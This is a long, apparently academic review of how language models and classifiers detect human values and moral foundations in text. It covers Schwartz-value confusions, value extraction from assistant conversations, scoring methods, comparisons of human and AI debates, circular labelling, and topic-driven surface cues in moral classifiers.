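Neighbours of the correct value on the circle accounted for 51 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance. Opposite values accounted for 6 per cent, compared with an expected 11 per cent. Chetvergov and colleagues estimated the chance rates by shuffling each model's wrong answers while keeping the number of times it had wrongly used each label, because a model that overuses "security" would often choose a neighbour of the correct value by accident.

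When a model confused a value with its neighbour on the circle, it ranked the correct value second or third in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for other errors. The models had evidently identified the right region but chosen the wrong value within it.

Several of these confusions ran mostly in one direction. The table shows each mistake as a share of the models' answers on texts about the value in question.

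| Mistake | Frequency | Reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity read as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition read as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation read as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The models mistook universalism for benevolence ten times as often as the reverse. Universalism is concern for everyone, while benevolence is concern only for the people one is close to. At least half of the models made this mistake on 23 texts, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models had typically reduced concern for everyone to care between individuals. In similar mistakes, the models read a text about following a rule as one about the safety that the rule provides, and an inherited custom as a case of obedience.

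These errors could mean that the models only partly grasp the values, or that the boundaries between the values are blurred, so that some texts have no single right answer. People also found the task difficult. Two annotators, working independently with definitions and examples, chose the same value only 62 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is to be expected if the boundaries are blurred.

The models did only slightly better on texts that people find clear, which suggests that blurred categories are not the main cause of the models' errors. The models were right 71 per cent of the time on the 611 texts for which both annotators had chosen the reference label, and the published figures imply about 65 per cent for the other 389. All the one-way confusions also remained among the clear texts.

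The direction of the errors supports the same conclusion. A vague boundary between two values should produce mistakes in both directions, as it does between stimulation and hedonism. It doesn't easily explain why universalism is mistaken for benevolence but hardly ever the reverse.

Another possible explanation is that the models relied on the everyday meanings of the values' names. In everyday English, giving money to strangers is benevolent, and "universalism" is a rare word that doesn't suggest kindness. A model that relied on these meanings would make this one-way mistake even if it noticed that a text was about all of humanity. Only the annotators had Schwartz's definitions, so adding them to the prompt would be a simple test of this explanation.

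The names can't fully explain the confusions, because all the models received the same names and their results differed enormously. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an older model built for programming, labelled universalism as benevolence in 80 per cent of cases, whereas Gemma-4-26B made most of the common confusions fairly rarely. The texts and names must therefore give at least a capable model enough information to distinguish the two values. Models more likely confuse universalism with benevolence because they only partly grasp the text or Schwartz's terminology, while stimulation and hedonism do seem to overlap.

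The absolute scores depend on how Chetvergov and colleagues made the reference labels. Two language models chose the labels, and only texts on which both agreed could enter the collection. Individual human judgements matched the labels 78 per cent of the time, less often than Gemma's first choices did. Gemma may have matched more often because it shares tendencies with the models that chose the labels, so the result doesn't show that it recognises values better than people. The selection also favoured clear examples, so ordinary texts would probably be harder.

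Small confusions can add up when researchers combine many labels into a profile of a group or a collection of texts. Across all the answers, the models overstated openness to change by about five percentage points and understated conservation by three. More than half of the errors moved a text from one broad region of the circle to another, although many were only one step long.

Confusing two similar values can also change the outcome of an argument in Bench-Capon's model. Suppose someone defends a basic income by saying that every human being is entitled to a secure home, and an opponent appeals to proportionality by replying that it gives people something for nothing. The audience ranks universalism above proportionality and proportionality above benevolence. The reply therefore fails, because the first argument rests on universalism. But if a detector labels that argument as benevolence,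 a plea for kindness to the poor, the model wrongly predicts that the reply will persuade the audience.

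## Detecting values in what language models write

A language model can write one speech for basic income that defends everyone's right to a secure home, and another against it that objects to giving people something for nothing. A detector may correctly find universalism in the first and proportionality in the second, but neither label shows which value the model favours, or whether it favours either. People also write things they don't believe, but a model does so whenever a user asks, so the difference between what a text expresses and what its writer believes matters even more here than it does for tweets.

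### Five relations between a text and a value

A text can relate to a value in at least five ways, and a detector can mistake any of them for another:

- It mentions the value, by naming or describing it.
- It attributes the value to someone else.
- It uses the value to persuade the reader.
- It endorses the value, presenting it as something the model itself accepts.
- It acts on the value, serving it where a different answer would not have.

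Four short answers show how these come apart:

- Refusal: a user wants to read a partner's messages, and the model answers, "I won't help with that. Your partner has a right to private conversations."
- Two-sided summary: "Supporters say a basic income would make people's lives secure. Critics say people should earn what they receive."
- Debate speech for a side that the user assigned: "No decent country leaves a family afraid of next month's rent. Support the basic income."
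- Choice: a user wants a flight, and the model answers, "I've picked the 9:40." This flight costs more than the others and has the lowest emissions.

| | Refusal | Summary | Debate speech | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Privacy | Security, proportionality | Security | Nothing |
| Attributes to others | Nothing | Both | Nothing | Nothing |
| Uses to persuade | Privacy, mildly | Nothing | Security | Nothing |
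| Endorses | Privacy | Neither | Unknown | Nothing openly |
| Acts on | Probably privacy | Perhaps even-handedness | Helpfulness to the user | Perhaps care for nature |

The refusal is the easiest case because its stated reason matches what the model does. A refusal that said only "I can't help with that" would be harder to interpret, since respect for privacy, obedience to the law and a rule set by the developer would explain it equally well.

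In the summary, the phrases "supporters say" and "critics say" show that the model is reporting views without endorsing them. If it added "The critics have the better case", it would endorse proportionality, although most of the text would stay the same. The debate speech has no such phrases and reads like sincere advocacy. Only the user's request shows that the model did not choose the side.

Most of the detectors described so far identify only whether a text mentions a value. A prompt that asks whether a text "involves" security is likely to get a yes for both the summary and the speech, and a detector that reads only the answer could not find any value in "I've picked the 9:40."

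### Extracting values from real conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, looked for values in the everyday answers of Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models did all the reading:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the answers in 91 per cent of them.
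2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required. A question about the capital of France dropped out, while one about whether to change careers stayed in. This left 308,210 conversations, or 44 per cent.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation and listed the assistant's values in labels of one to four words.
4. A program grouped labels with similar meanings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku named the groups. Repeating this step sorted 3,307 labels into 266 small groups, 26 larger ones and finally five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. The researchers then corrected the names by hand.

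The prompt in step 3 defines values broadly. The assistant can express one by helping users pursue their own values, by how it frames an answer, by raising a new consideration or by redirecting a request. For example, telling someone in a job that doesn't suit them to use the time to learn new skills counts as valuing professional growth.

The most common labels were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Most other labels were very rare. Practical and epistemic values together made up more than half of all labels.

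In one conversation from a public collection of ChatGPT logs, a user asked for a shorter product title for a shop, and the model supplied it. The extraction prompt returned helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter version, which counts only values the model explicitly states, returned none. The user had asked for brevity, so "efficiency" here mainly records that the model followed the request.

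In the other conversation, a user wanted proof that Islam forbids currency trading. The model set out both scholarly positions and recommended asking a qualified scholar. The extraction prompt returned epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The results did not include the user's religious conviction, so the prompt can separate some values attributed to others from the model's own.

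The method has more trouble with texts that users ask the model to write. Huang and colleagues give the example of a prayer, where religious devotion guides what the model writes, but it is doubtful that the model holds this value. They also had Claude classify how the assistant responded to each user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. Claude chose "strong support" too often when the task was to write persuasive text, such as a social media post. Debate speeches pose the same problem. This error affects a main result, because strong support was the most common response, at 28.2 per cent of conversations.

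Small differences between prompts also change how often values are found. The prompt for users' values counted only explicit statements and found at least one in 45 per cent of conversations. The prompt for response types also allowed values that users "strongly imply", and 64 per cent of conversations met that standard. Claude's values, which could be implicit, appeared in nearly 99 per cent. The gap between 45 and 99 per cent is therefore weak evidence that Claude expresses more values than its users do.

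Six people checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the extracted values acceptable in all but one (98.8 per cent). The reviewers had to think of the values they would have listed themselves, but they also saw the model's list and its reasoning. Nobody measured how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

### Scoring support and opposition

The labels from *Values in the Wild* don't fit a fixed list and don't record opposition. Two other methods supply both.

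*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of about 5,000 model answers to 2,500 questions, with each answer scored on each of the ten Schwartz values. An answer gets +1 for a value if it clearly aligns with that value or is mainly guided by it, −1 if it opposes or undermines it, and 0 if there is no obvious connection. One of the questions is how much hitmen cost. An answer that warns the user about the law might get +1 for security and conformity, while an answer that quotes a price would get −1 for both.

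GPT-4 annotated every answer five times, using 58 narrower value items that combine into the ten values. The five prompts presented the items all at once, in two halves, one by one, in a different order, or with GPT-4 in the role of a sociologist and psychologist. The final label was the majority vote. When the five annotations differed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology revised the result.

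The +1 label does not distinguish answers guided by a value from answers that only align with it. The warning about hitmen aligns with security whether it came from concern for safety or from a trained habit. The results also depend on the questions. Security, conformity and benevolence came up often and hedonism rarely, but the questions came from people trying to provoke harmful answers, and few such questions would give a model reason to discuss pleasure.

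Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, score single statements instead of whole answers:

1. A program cuts a long text into pieces of about 250 tokens.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns each piece into short statements of what the author cares about, such as "Feeling happy to be back" in a place.
3. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that they fine-tuned for this task, estimates the probability that a statement is relevant to a given value. Statements at or below 0.5 drop out.
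4. For the rest, ValueLlama estimates the probabilities that the statement supports the value, opposes it or could do either. If "either" is the likeliest answer, the statement drops out too.
5. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, and the value's overall score is the average over all the remaining statements.

Suppose an answer contains the statement "People need to know they can keep their home." ValueLlama might give it 0.90 for supporting security and 0.04 for opposing it, for a score of 0.86. A second statement, "Too much security makes people idle", might get 0.10 and 0.70, for a score of −0.60. The answer then has one strong statement on each side, but its average is (0.86 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.13, which looks like mild support for security.

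The average also ignores how often a value comes up. A thousand pages with one statement that scores 0.86 get the same result as a single page with a hundred such statements. The method measures the direction of what a text says about a value, so it can't replace a count of the statements.

Attribution can go wrong in step 2. The instructions ask for the author's own values, and in one blog post the method rightly ignored the words "friendly" and "goal", which described a classmate. But if it shortened "Critics say people should earn what they receive" to "People should earn what they receive", the later steps would have no record that the view was the critics'. Four trained annotators reviewed 88 statements from blogs and judged that about 90 per cent expressed a value and described the author accurately. Bloggers mostly speak for themselves, so this is weak evidence that the method attributes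 values correctly in summaries and debate speeches.

ValueLlama correctly judged whether a test item supported or opposed a value for 91.5 per cent of 200 items, compared with 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. The items came from psychologists' questionnaires, which are much clearer than ordinary text. Of the 200 items, 146 supported the value, so a program that always answered "support" would have scored 73 per cent.

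On 791 blogs, the scores hardly matched those of an established word list for the same values. For each of four broad groups of Schwartz values, the correlation between the two methods' scores was between 0.04 and 0.09. Correlations this small mean the two tools measure almost entirely different things, though Ye and colleagues count them as support for their method because they are positive.

They also tested whether a model's value scores predict how safe it is. Given two models, a simple classifier using their value scores picked the safer one 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for a classifier using the models' questionnaire answers and 50 per cent for chance. However, the value scores came from the models' answers to prompts in the same benchmark that supplied the safety ratings. An answer that refuses to help with a crime would raise both, so the result is only weak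 evidence that value scores predict safety in other settings.

### Broad within a speech, narrow across answers

Debates are a useful test of value detection because debaters argue assigned positions, so the values they express are not necessarily their own. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI debates on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. Each topic had one human debate and five generated ones, four from general-purpose models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude-3.6 Sonnet) and one from R-Debater, a system built for debating. The generated debates matched the human ones in topic, number of turns and approximate length.

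One program extracted the reasons from each speech and paired each with the claim it supported. Another gave every such pair a score from 0 to 1 for each of the ten Schwartz values and converted the scores into shares that add up to one. Averaging these shares gives a profile *P* for a speech or a whole debate. Its entropy measures how widely the speech or debate spreads its appeals:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*)

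The sum runs over the ten values *v*. If a speech appeals to only one value, *H* is 0. With natural logarithms, *H* is 0.69 for two equally weighted values and 2.30 for all ten. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the equivalent number of equally weighted values.

| | Human debates | AI systems, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Values with at least a 5% share of the debate | 4.9 | 5.4 to 5.6 |
| Entropy of one speech | 1.25 | 1.47 to 1.55 |
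| The same as a number of equal values (calculated) | 3.5 | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| Entropy of the whole debate | 1.65 | 1.71 to 1.76 |
| The same as a number of equal values (calculated) | 5.2 | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| Judges' rating for clarity of values, out of 7 | 5.8 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Judges' rating for focus on a core of values, out of 7 | 5.9 | 4.7 to 5.5 |

The AI systems used about one more value per speech than the human debaters, and differences in length, repetition and vocabulary did not explain the gap. The gap was much smaller for whole debates, which suggests that the humans covered much of the same range but concentrated on fewer values at a time. When debating whether love is a necessity for humanity, the humans repeatedly appealed to universalism and benevolence, while R-Debater also appealed to pleasure, achievement, security, conformity and free choice.

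The program that scored the values had an F1 of 0.82 and a precision of 0.74 against the majority labels of human annotators. About a quarter of the values it identified were therefore wrong, and these errors, including confusions between neighbouring values, make a speech look less focused. The annotators checked only speeches from the human competitions, so the error rate on AI speeches is unknown. A difference between the two rates could distort the comparison of human and AI speeches.

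The judges provide better evidence because they did not rely on the program. Li and colleagues recruited 120 people with experience in university debating and hid the source of each debate. When a direct comparison included a human debate, the judges chose it as the more focused 74 per cent of the time, but they rated GPT-5.4 slightly above the humans for clarity. The study is evidence about how AI systems write debates, and Li and colleagues say it isn't evidence of a model's beliefs or moral commitments.

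An earlier study by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, seems to point the other way, since it found that models draw on a narrower set of values than people do. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with 51,776 human judgements and the reasons people gave. A model rewrote the posts to disguise their origin. Ten language models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, about 32 times on average, and gave their reasons.

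An existing classifier extracted values from all the reasons, and the researchers sorted the values into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues measured the spread of values within a speech, using ten broad values, while Russo and colleagues measured it across many answers, using 60 finer ones. A model that appeals to the same five values in every answer looks broad in any one answer and narrow across a thousand. People who each appeal to two values, but not the same two, show the opposite pattern.

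Part of the narrowness may come from comparing 32 answers from one model with answers from a crowd. The model's answers are more like those of one person answering 32 times, who would also repeat favourite reasons. But the effect on users is more relevant. When millions of people ask the same few models for advice, they would meet a smaller range of reasons than they would on the forum, whatever the cause.

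### Values in short answers, long answers and choices

If a value profile describes a stable trait, it should not depend much on the length of the answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this with small models from five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They mainly used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of values for each action. In one, Emma has to decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it is linked to honesty and courage, among other values, and keeping it secret to privacy and independence.

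For short answers, the model only picked an action. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and updated each value's rating with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games. For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. For example, if privacy first appeared in the third of ten arguments, its position was 0.3. A lower average position across dilemmas meant a stronger preference.

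The preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with lists of five. Models further trained to follow instructions and human preferences were usually somewhat more consistent, but not reliably so between lists of different lengths.

Some of the mismatch is probably noise. The model OLMo was inconsistent even when it wrote the same kind of list repeatedly, so its long answers could hardly have matched its short ones. The two methods also measure different things, since a value can support the chosen option in many dilemmas without being the first reason that comes up. Even so, a questionnaire of one-word answers is a poor guide to the values these models express in an essay, though larger and newer models may be more consistent.

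Choices can also reveal values that a model never states. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 small tasks to six models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each, and to 100 people in the United States. On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people.

| Task | People | Models |
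|---|---|---|
| Pay $15.00 instead of $12.50 to a shop that does not sell customers' data | 70% | 100% for all six |
| Pay $50 at a farmers' market instead of $45 at a chain store | 76% | 100% for Claude, at most 5% for the others |
| Choose a costlier flight with the lowest emissions | 28% | 0% to about 50% |
| Average restaurant tip | 19.1% | 9.0% to 18.9% |

A choice, like a bare refusal, can have several explanations, so these results don't establish that the models care more about privacy than people do. The spending was also hypothetical for both the models and the people. GPT-3.5 tipped 9 per cent, which could reflect thrift or ignorance of American custom. When the researchers set the task in Japan, where tipping is considered rude, the models' tips fell only slightly, so habit seems a better explanation than respect for waiters or for local norms. Reordering the options also changed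 the models' choices substantially, although no order made them resemble people's choices.

### When one model labels another

A language model does at least some of the labelling in all of these studies except the one by Arunasalam and colleagues. In *Values in the Wild*, models from one family wrote most of the answers, extracted the values and named the categories. This creates two risks.

One problem is that the labeller may share a blind spot with the model that wrote the text. If a model tends to recommend the officially approved option and treats this as neutral advice, a labeller with the same tendency may fail to label it as valuing authority, and authority will be missing from the profile. Reviewers who look mainly at the reported values can catch false positives but may not notice what is missing.

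The other is that the model writing the answers and the model labelling them share a vocabulary, since both are Claude. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour because its training stresses helpfulness. "Helpful" was also the most common label. They add that Claude may understand the principles behind its own answers better than another model would. Both could be true. Having another company's model label the same conversations would help to distinguish the two effects, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same things.

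Vocabulary could also have affected the comparison by Russo and colleagues. They trained their classifier on a collection of values that language models had generated and people had checked. A model that writes "this respects your autonomy" uses the classifier's own terms, but the classifier may assign a less common value to a commenter's "your wedding, your rules", which means much the same. This would make people look more varied than they are, though it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 81.6 and 35.2 per cent.

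ValueLlama's results may partly reflect its own tendencies as a labeller. It labelled about 73 per cent of the scored statements about conformity in human blogs as opposing it, and about 72 per cent of those in the answers of 17 language models (both figures are calculated from the published counts). The similarity could be a coincidence, since the bloggers were writing about their lives and the models were answering invented dilemmas. Or ValueLlama may tend to read statements about conformity as opposition, whoever wrote them.

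When Ye and colleagues compared the 17 models, scores for neighbouring Schwartz values tended to rise and fall together, as the theory predicts. They took this as evidence that the method is valid, but they also suggest that ValueLlama, which labels the values, may have learned in training how the values relate. If so, the pattern could come from the labeller rather than from the models.

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o both as the labeller and as one of the models under study. GPT-4o named the value behind each option in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, and then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose between the options. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. If GPT-4o tends to label the options it tends to choose as "growth", its own result is partly circular. The other two models' choices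 are better evidence, unless they share that tendency.

Human checks reduce these worries by different amounts, depending on what the people did.

| Study | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reviewed the model's values for 80 conversations | 98.8% acceptable |
| Chen, Choi and colleagues | Reviewed 800 of the model's labels and reasons | 92% accepted by both reviewers |
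| Yao and colleagues | Labelled 200 answers from scratch, then revised GPT-4's labels | People agreed much more when revising |
| Li and colleagues | Labelled reasons from human debates independently | F1 of 0.82 |
| Nair and Wang | Inspected samples of GPT-4o's labels | "Generally accurate" |

Yao and colleagues took the higher agreement as a sign that GPT-4's labels were good, but people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree even if it is mediocre, because a plausible label is easy to accept. For the same reason, the 98.8 and 92 per cent figures show only that people found the labels acceptable, and they might have chosen different ones themselves. The F1 of 0.82 looks worse but comes from a harder test. A direct test of circularity would compare a labelling model's errors on text from its own model family with its errors on other text, and none of these checks did that.

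### From a value profile to a character

A value profile is reasonable evidence of what a model's users read. It can also show changes between two versions of a model if the questions and the labeller stay the same. Rare labels can also be useful. Huang and colleagues found a few conversations with values such as "dominance" and "amorality", and passed them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible cases of users getting around the model's safeguards.

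Character usually means a disposition that persists when the request, the setting and the downsides of acting on it change. Schwartz similarly defines values as goals that apply across situations. In Claude's conversations, transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least from task to task, which makes them the best candidates for character in this sense. But an assistant's job demands these qualities. Callers likewise learn little about a call-centre worker's convictions from the worker's helpfulness, because the job requires it.

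Resistance is more informative because the values the model expresses conflict with the request. Claude strongly resisted users' values in 3 per cent of conversations, and it stated ethical and epistemic values more often when it resisted or reframed what users wanted. In such cases the model both endorses a value and acts on it. Even then, it might be following a narrow rule about forbidden requests, and its stated reason may not be what caused the refusal.

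Prompts can also change a model's value profile. When Russo and colleagues gave models a sample of the values people tend to raise on a topic, the diversity of values in the models' answers rose by 13 per cent, so the narrow profile was at least partly a default rather than a fixed limit.

A stronger test of character would follow one value through several of the relations in the first table. For privacy, researchers could check whether a model raises it unprompted, still gives up something else for it when the order of the options is swapped, and refuses to help a user open a partner's messages even when the user has a sympathetic excuse. They could also assign the model both sides of a debate on surveillance. If privacy shaped its speeches on both sides, the assigned side alone could not explain it, though the topic still might.

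## Whether detectors follow values or the words and topics that accompany them

Speakers in a debate on surveillance bring up privacy whichever side they take, so a detector could do well on such debates by reporting privacy whenever a text mentions cameras. It would be relying on a surface cue, which is a word, topic or style that often accompanies a value in the training data without expressing it. The same detector would wrongly report privacy in a text about buying a camera for a holiday, and miss it in one about a landlord who opens tenants' letters.

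A correct answer on a familiar kind of text often doesn't show whether a detector relies on cues. One of the Russian texts that Chetvergov and colleagues used advises people to study and gain knowledge independently. The model GLM-4.7-Flash correctly chose self-direction, citing the text's emphasis on independence. But "independently" nearly names the value, so a simple word match would have given the same answer.

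A detector that used only a tweet's topic could also score about as well as some existing methods. In the Twitter corpus, which covers seven topics, #MeToo tweets account for 941 of the 1,573 cases of degradation, the vice side of purity (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022, *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*). Suppose a detector reported degradation for every #MeToo tweet and for no others. Its recall would be 941 / 1,573 = 0.60. Since there are about 4,900 #MeToo tweets, its precision would be about 0.19 and its F1 about 0.29. In the tests by Preniqi and colleagues, which used a different mix of texts, a word list scored 0.28 on degradation and MoralBERT scored 0.25. But the topic rule would find no degradation in tweets about a hurricane.

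### Hard cases

Cues and values come apart most clearly in sentences like these, which all contain a word connected with loyalty:

| Case | Sentence | Moral content |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "He was never loyal to anyone but himself." | Condemns disloyalty |
| Irony | "How loyal of you to leave the day the money ran out." | Condemns betrayal |
| Quoting an opponent | "They call everyone who asks a question a traitor." | Reports an appeal to loyalty and probably objects to it |
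| Non-moral sense | "Your loyalty points expire in March." | None |

A detector that only looks for "loyal", "loyalty" and "traitor" would label all four examples as loyalty. If one label covers both loyalty and betrayal, the detector would be right about the negated and ironic sentences, and arguably about the quotation, so its only clear error would be the loyalty points. If loyalty and betrayal have separate labels, it would also get the negated and ironic sentences wrong, because they belong under betrayal.

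Even with separate labels, a detector that ignores negation can give the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues quote an #AllLivesMatter tweet whose writer supports civil disobedience but rejects "violence, pillage & mayhem". A detector could miss the rejection, report subversion because of the word "mayhem", and still be right, because the subversion label covers condemning disorder as well as calling for it.

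Liscio and colleagues gave virtues and vices separate labels. Across their tests of a BERT classifier, only 2 to 4 per cent of the errors confused a virtue with the vice of the same foundation. This is weak evidence that the classifier understood negation or irony, because most tweets contain neither and people usually describe care and harm in different words, such as "help" and "kill".

### New topics on the same platform

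A better test is to change the topic, because the values stay the same but topic cues no longer help the detector. Liscio and colleagues did this with the seven topics of the Twitter corpus. They trained BERT on six topics and tested it on the seventh, then made the task harder by training it on one topic and testing it on the other six. The table shows micro-F1 averaged over the seven possible splits for each setup.

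| Training tweets | Test tweets | F1 | F1 of always answering "non-moral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | One topic | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Six other topics | One topic | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Same six topics | Six topics | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| One other topic | Six topics | 0.53 | 0.46 |

A classifier trained on six other topics kept about 70 per cent of its lead over the "non-moral" baseline, while one trained on a single other topic kept only about a quarter. Variety probably helps because a word like "Baltimore" stops being a reliable clue to betrayal once the training data include many kinds of betrayal. But six topics also supply about six times as many examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

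The averages hide two topics on which the classifier did worse than if it had always answered "non-moral". When trained on the other six topics, it had an F1 of 0.84 on the hate speech tweets, compared with 0.92 for that baseline, and 0.63 on the Baltimore tweets, compared with 0.65.

BERT also made different kinds of errors on new topics. In about 20 per cent of its errors on a topic it had trained on, no annotator agreed with its answer. This share doubled to 40 per cent when it had trained only on the six other topics. With only one training topic, the most common error was to label a moral tweet non-moral, as one would expect if those tweets lacked the words the classifier had learned.

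A little training on the new topic restored most of the lost performance. A classifier trained on six topics needed only 10 per cent of the seventh topic's tweets to match one trained on 90 per cent of them. But the extra training made it worse on the original topics, which is called catastrophic forgetting. With the full training set for the new topic, average F1 on the old topics fell from 0.73 to 0.66.

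The classifier seems to forget the old topics partly because it learns from the new tweets how common moral content is. F1 on the old topics fell by 15 points after training on the hate speech tweets, which are nearly all non-moral, and by only two points after training on the Black Lives Matter tweets, where moral content is common.

All of these tests stay within one corpus. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the "domains" are only topics in a single Twitter dataset with one annotation scheme. The drop from 0.73 to 0.65 would probably be larger if the source changed as well.

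### Which words a classifier relies on

The F1 scores show that topic matters, but not which words are responsible. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tomea, a method for identifying those words. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a classifier's answer among the words of a text.

Suppose a tweet consists of two words, "Baltimore betrayed". The calculation needs the classifier's probability of betrayal for every combination of the words (the numbers are invented):

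| Words the classifier receives | Probability of betrayal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| "Baltimore" | 0.25 |
| "betrayed" | 0.55 |
| "Baltimore betrayed" | 0.85 |

Adding "Baltimore" to an empty text raises the probability by 0.20, and adding it to "betrayed" raises it by 0.30. Its Shapley value is the average:

- "Baltimore": (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25
- "betrayed": (0.50 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.55

The two values add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.85. The city's name accounts for almost a third of that rise, although naming a city is not an accusation. Longer texts have more combinations, over a million for 20 words, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

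Tomea calculates these values for every word in every tweet on a topic, combines different forms of the same word and adds up each word's values. It then expresses each total as a number of standard deviations above or below the average across words. This produces a list of the words that most influence the classifier for each moral value and topic.

| Word | Value | Impact on one topic | Impact on another |
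|---|---|---|---|
| "equality" | Fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| "treason" | Betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| "brotherhood" | Purity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
| "embarrassing" | Degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

"Equality" is an ordinary way to appeal to fairness, so it makes sense for the classifier to rely on it for both topics. "Brotherhood" looks much more like a surface cue, because it suggests loyalty and has no obvious connection with purity. Perhaps it often appeared next to religious language in the All Lives Matter tweets.

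The differences between topics are harder to interpret. Liscio and colleagues take them as a sign that moral language depends on the subject. For example, "overthrow" and "mayhem" indicate subversion in the All Lives Matter tweets, whereas "defiance" and "encourage" indicate it in the Black Lives Matter tweets, where people often approve of subversion. But Tomea adds up a word's values across all tweets, so a frequent word can get a higher total than a rare one that influences each answer just as much. The gap for "treason" may therefore partly reflect how often people used the word.

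Tomea also uses the word lists to calculate a distance between topics. For each value, it measures how much the shared words' impacts differ between the two topics, then combines the ten results. When a classifier for one topic labelled tweets on another, F1 tended to be lower the larger the distance between the topics, with a correlation of −0.79.

This fits the idea that classifiers fail on new topics because they rely on the wrong words, but it isn't strong evidence for it. The Baltimore and hate speech tweets contain so few examples of some values that both the word lists and the F1 scores are poor, which alone would produce a correlation. Each classifier had also trained on the other six topics before specialising in its own, so none of the test topics were really new to it.

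People's judgements matched Tomea's distances only moderately. Three people compared word lists from three topics at a time and judged which two were most alike. The correlation between their judgements and Tomea's distances was 0.40 overall, 0.74 for fairness and −0.05 for purity, where the two were essentially unrelated.

### New sources

Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, tested larger changes. They used the Twitter corpus without the #MeToo tweets, tweets about Covid-19, tweets by members of the US Congress, and passages from the eMFD news data. Their method tries to align the datasets, so that a classifier can't tell which one a text comes from. It has four parts:

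1. BERT turns each text into a vector, and an extra layer adjusts it.
2. One output predicts the ten virtues and vices.
3. Another output predicts which dataset the text comes from. Training changes BERT to make this prediction fail, as in the adversarial version of MoralBERT.
4. A third output tries to rebuild the original vector. Without it, BERT could hide the dataset by erasing most of the text's content.

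The quantity that training minimises combines these aims:

*L* = *L*(values) + *a* × *L*(rebuilding) + *b* × *L*(adjustment) − *c* × *L*(dataset)

Each *L* on the right measures one kind of error, and *a*, *b* and *c* set how much the errors count. The classifier's error in identifying the dataset is subtracted, so the total falls when the classifier fails. This requires texts from the new source, but not labels for them.

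Guo and colleagues compared it with three alternatives: similarity to seed words, which needs no training on labelled texts; ordinary BERT; and BERT trained without the easiest examples, which they removed by repeatedly dropping texts that a very simple classifier could label correctly. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each value is.

| Training data | Test data | Seed words | BERT | BERT without easy examples | Aligned BERT |
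|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Congress tweets | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Twitter corpus | Covid tweets | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Twitter corpus | News | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Covid, Congress and news | Twitter corpus | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The third alternative, removing the easiest training examples, gives the most direct evidence that detectors rely on surface cues. Removing the easiest half of the Twitter corpus raised F1 on Covid tweets from 0.49 to 0.61, and also raised it on the Congress tweets and the news. Losing half the training data would normally lower F1, so the easy examples had probably taught BERT shortcuts that worked only on the original tweets. Removing easy examples from the news data did not help. Guo and colleagues suggest that the filter discarded useful texts there because the news labels are so noisy.

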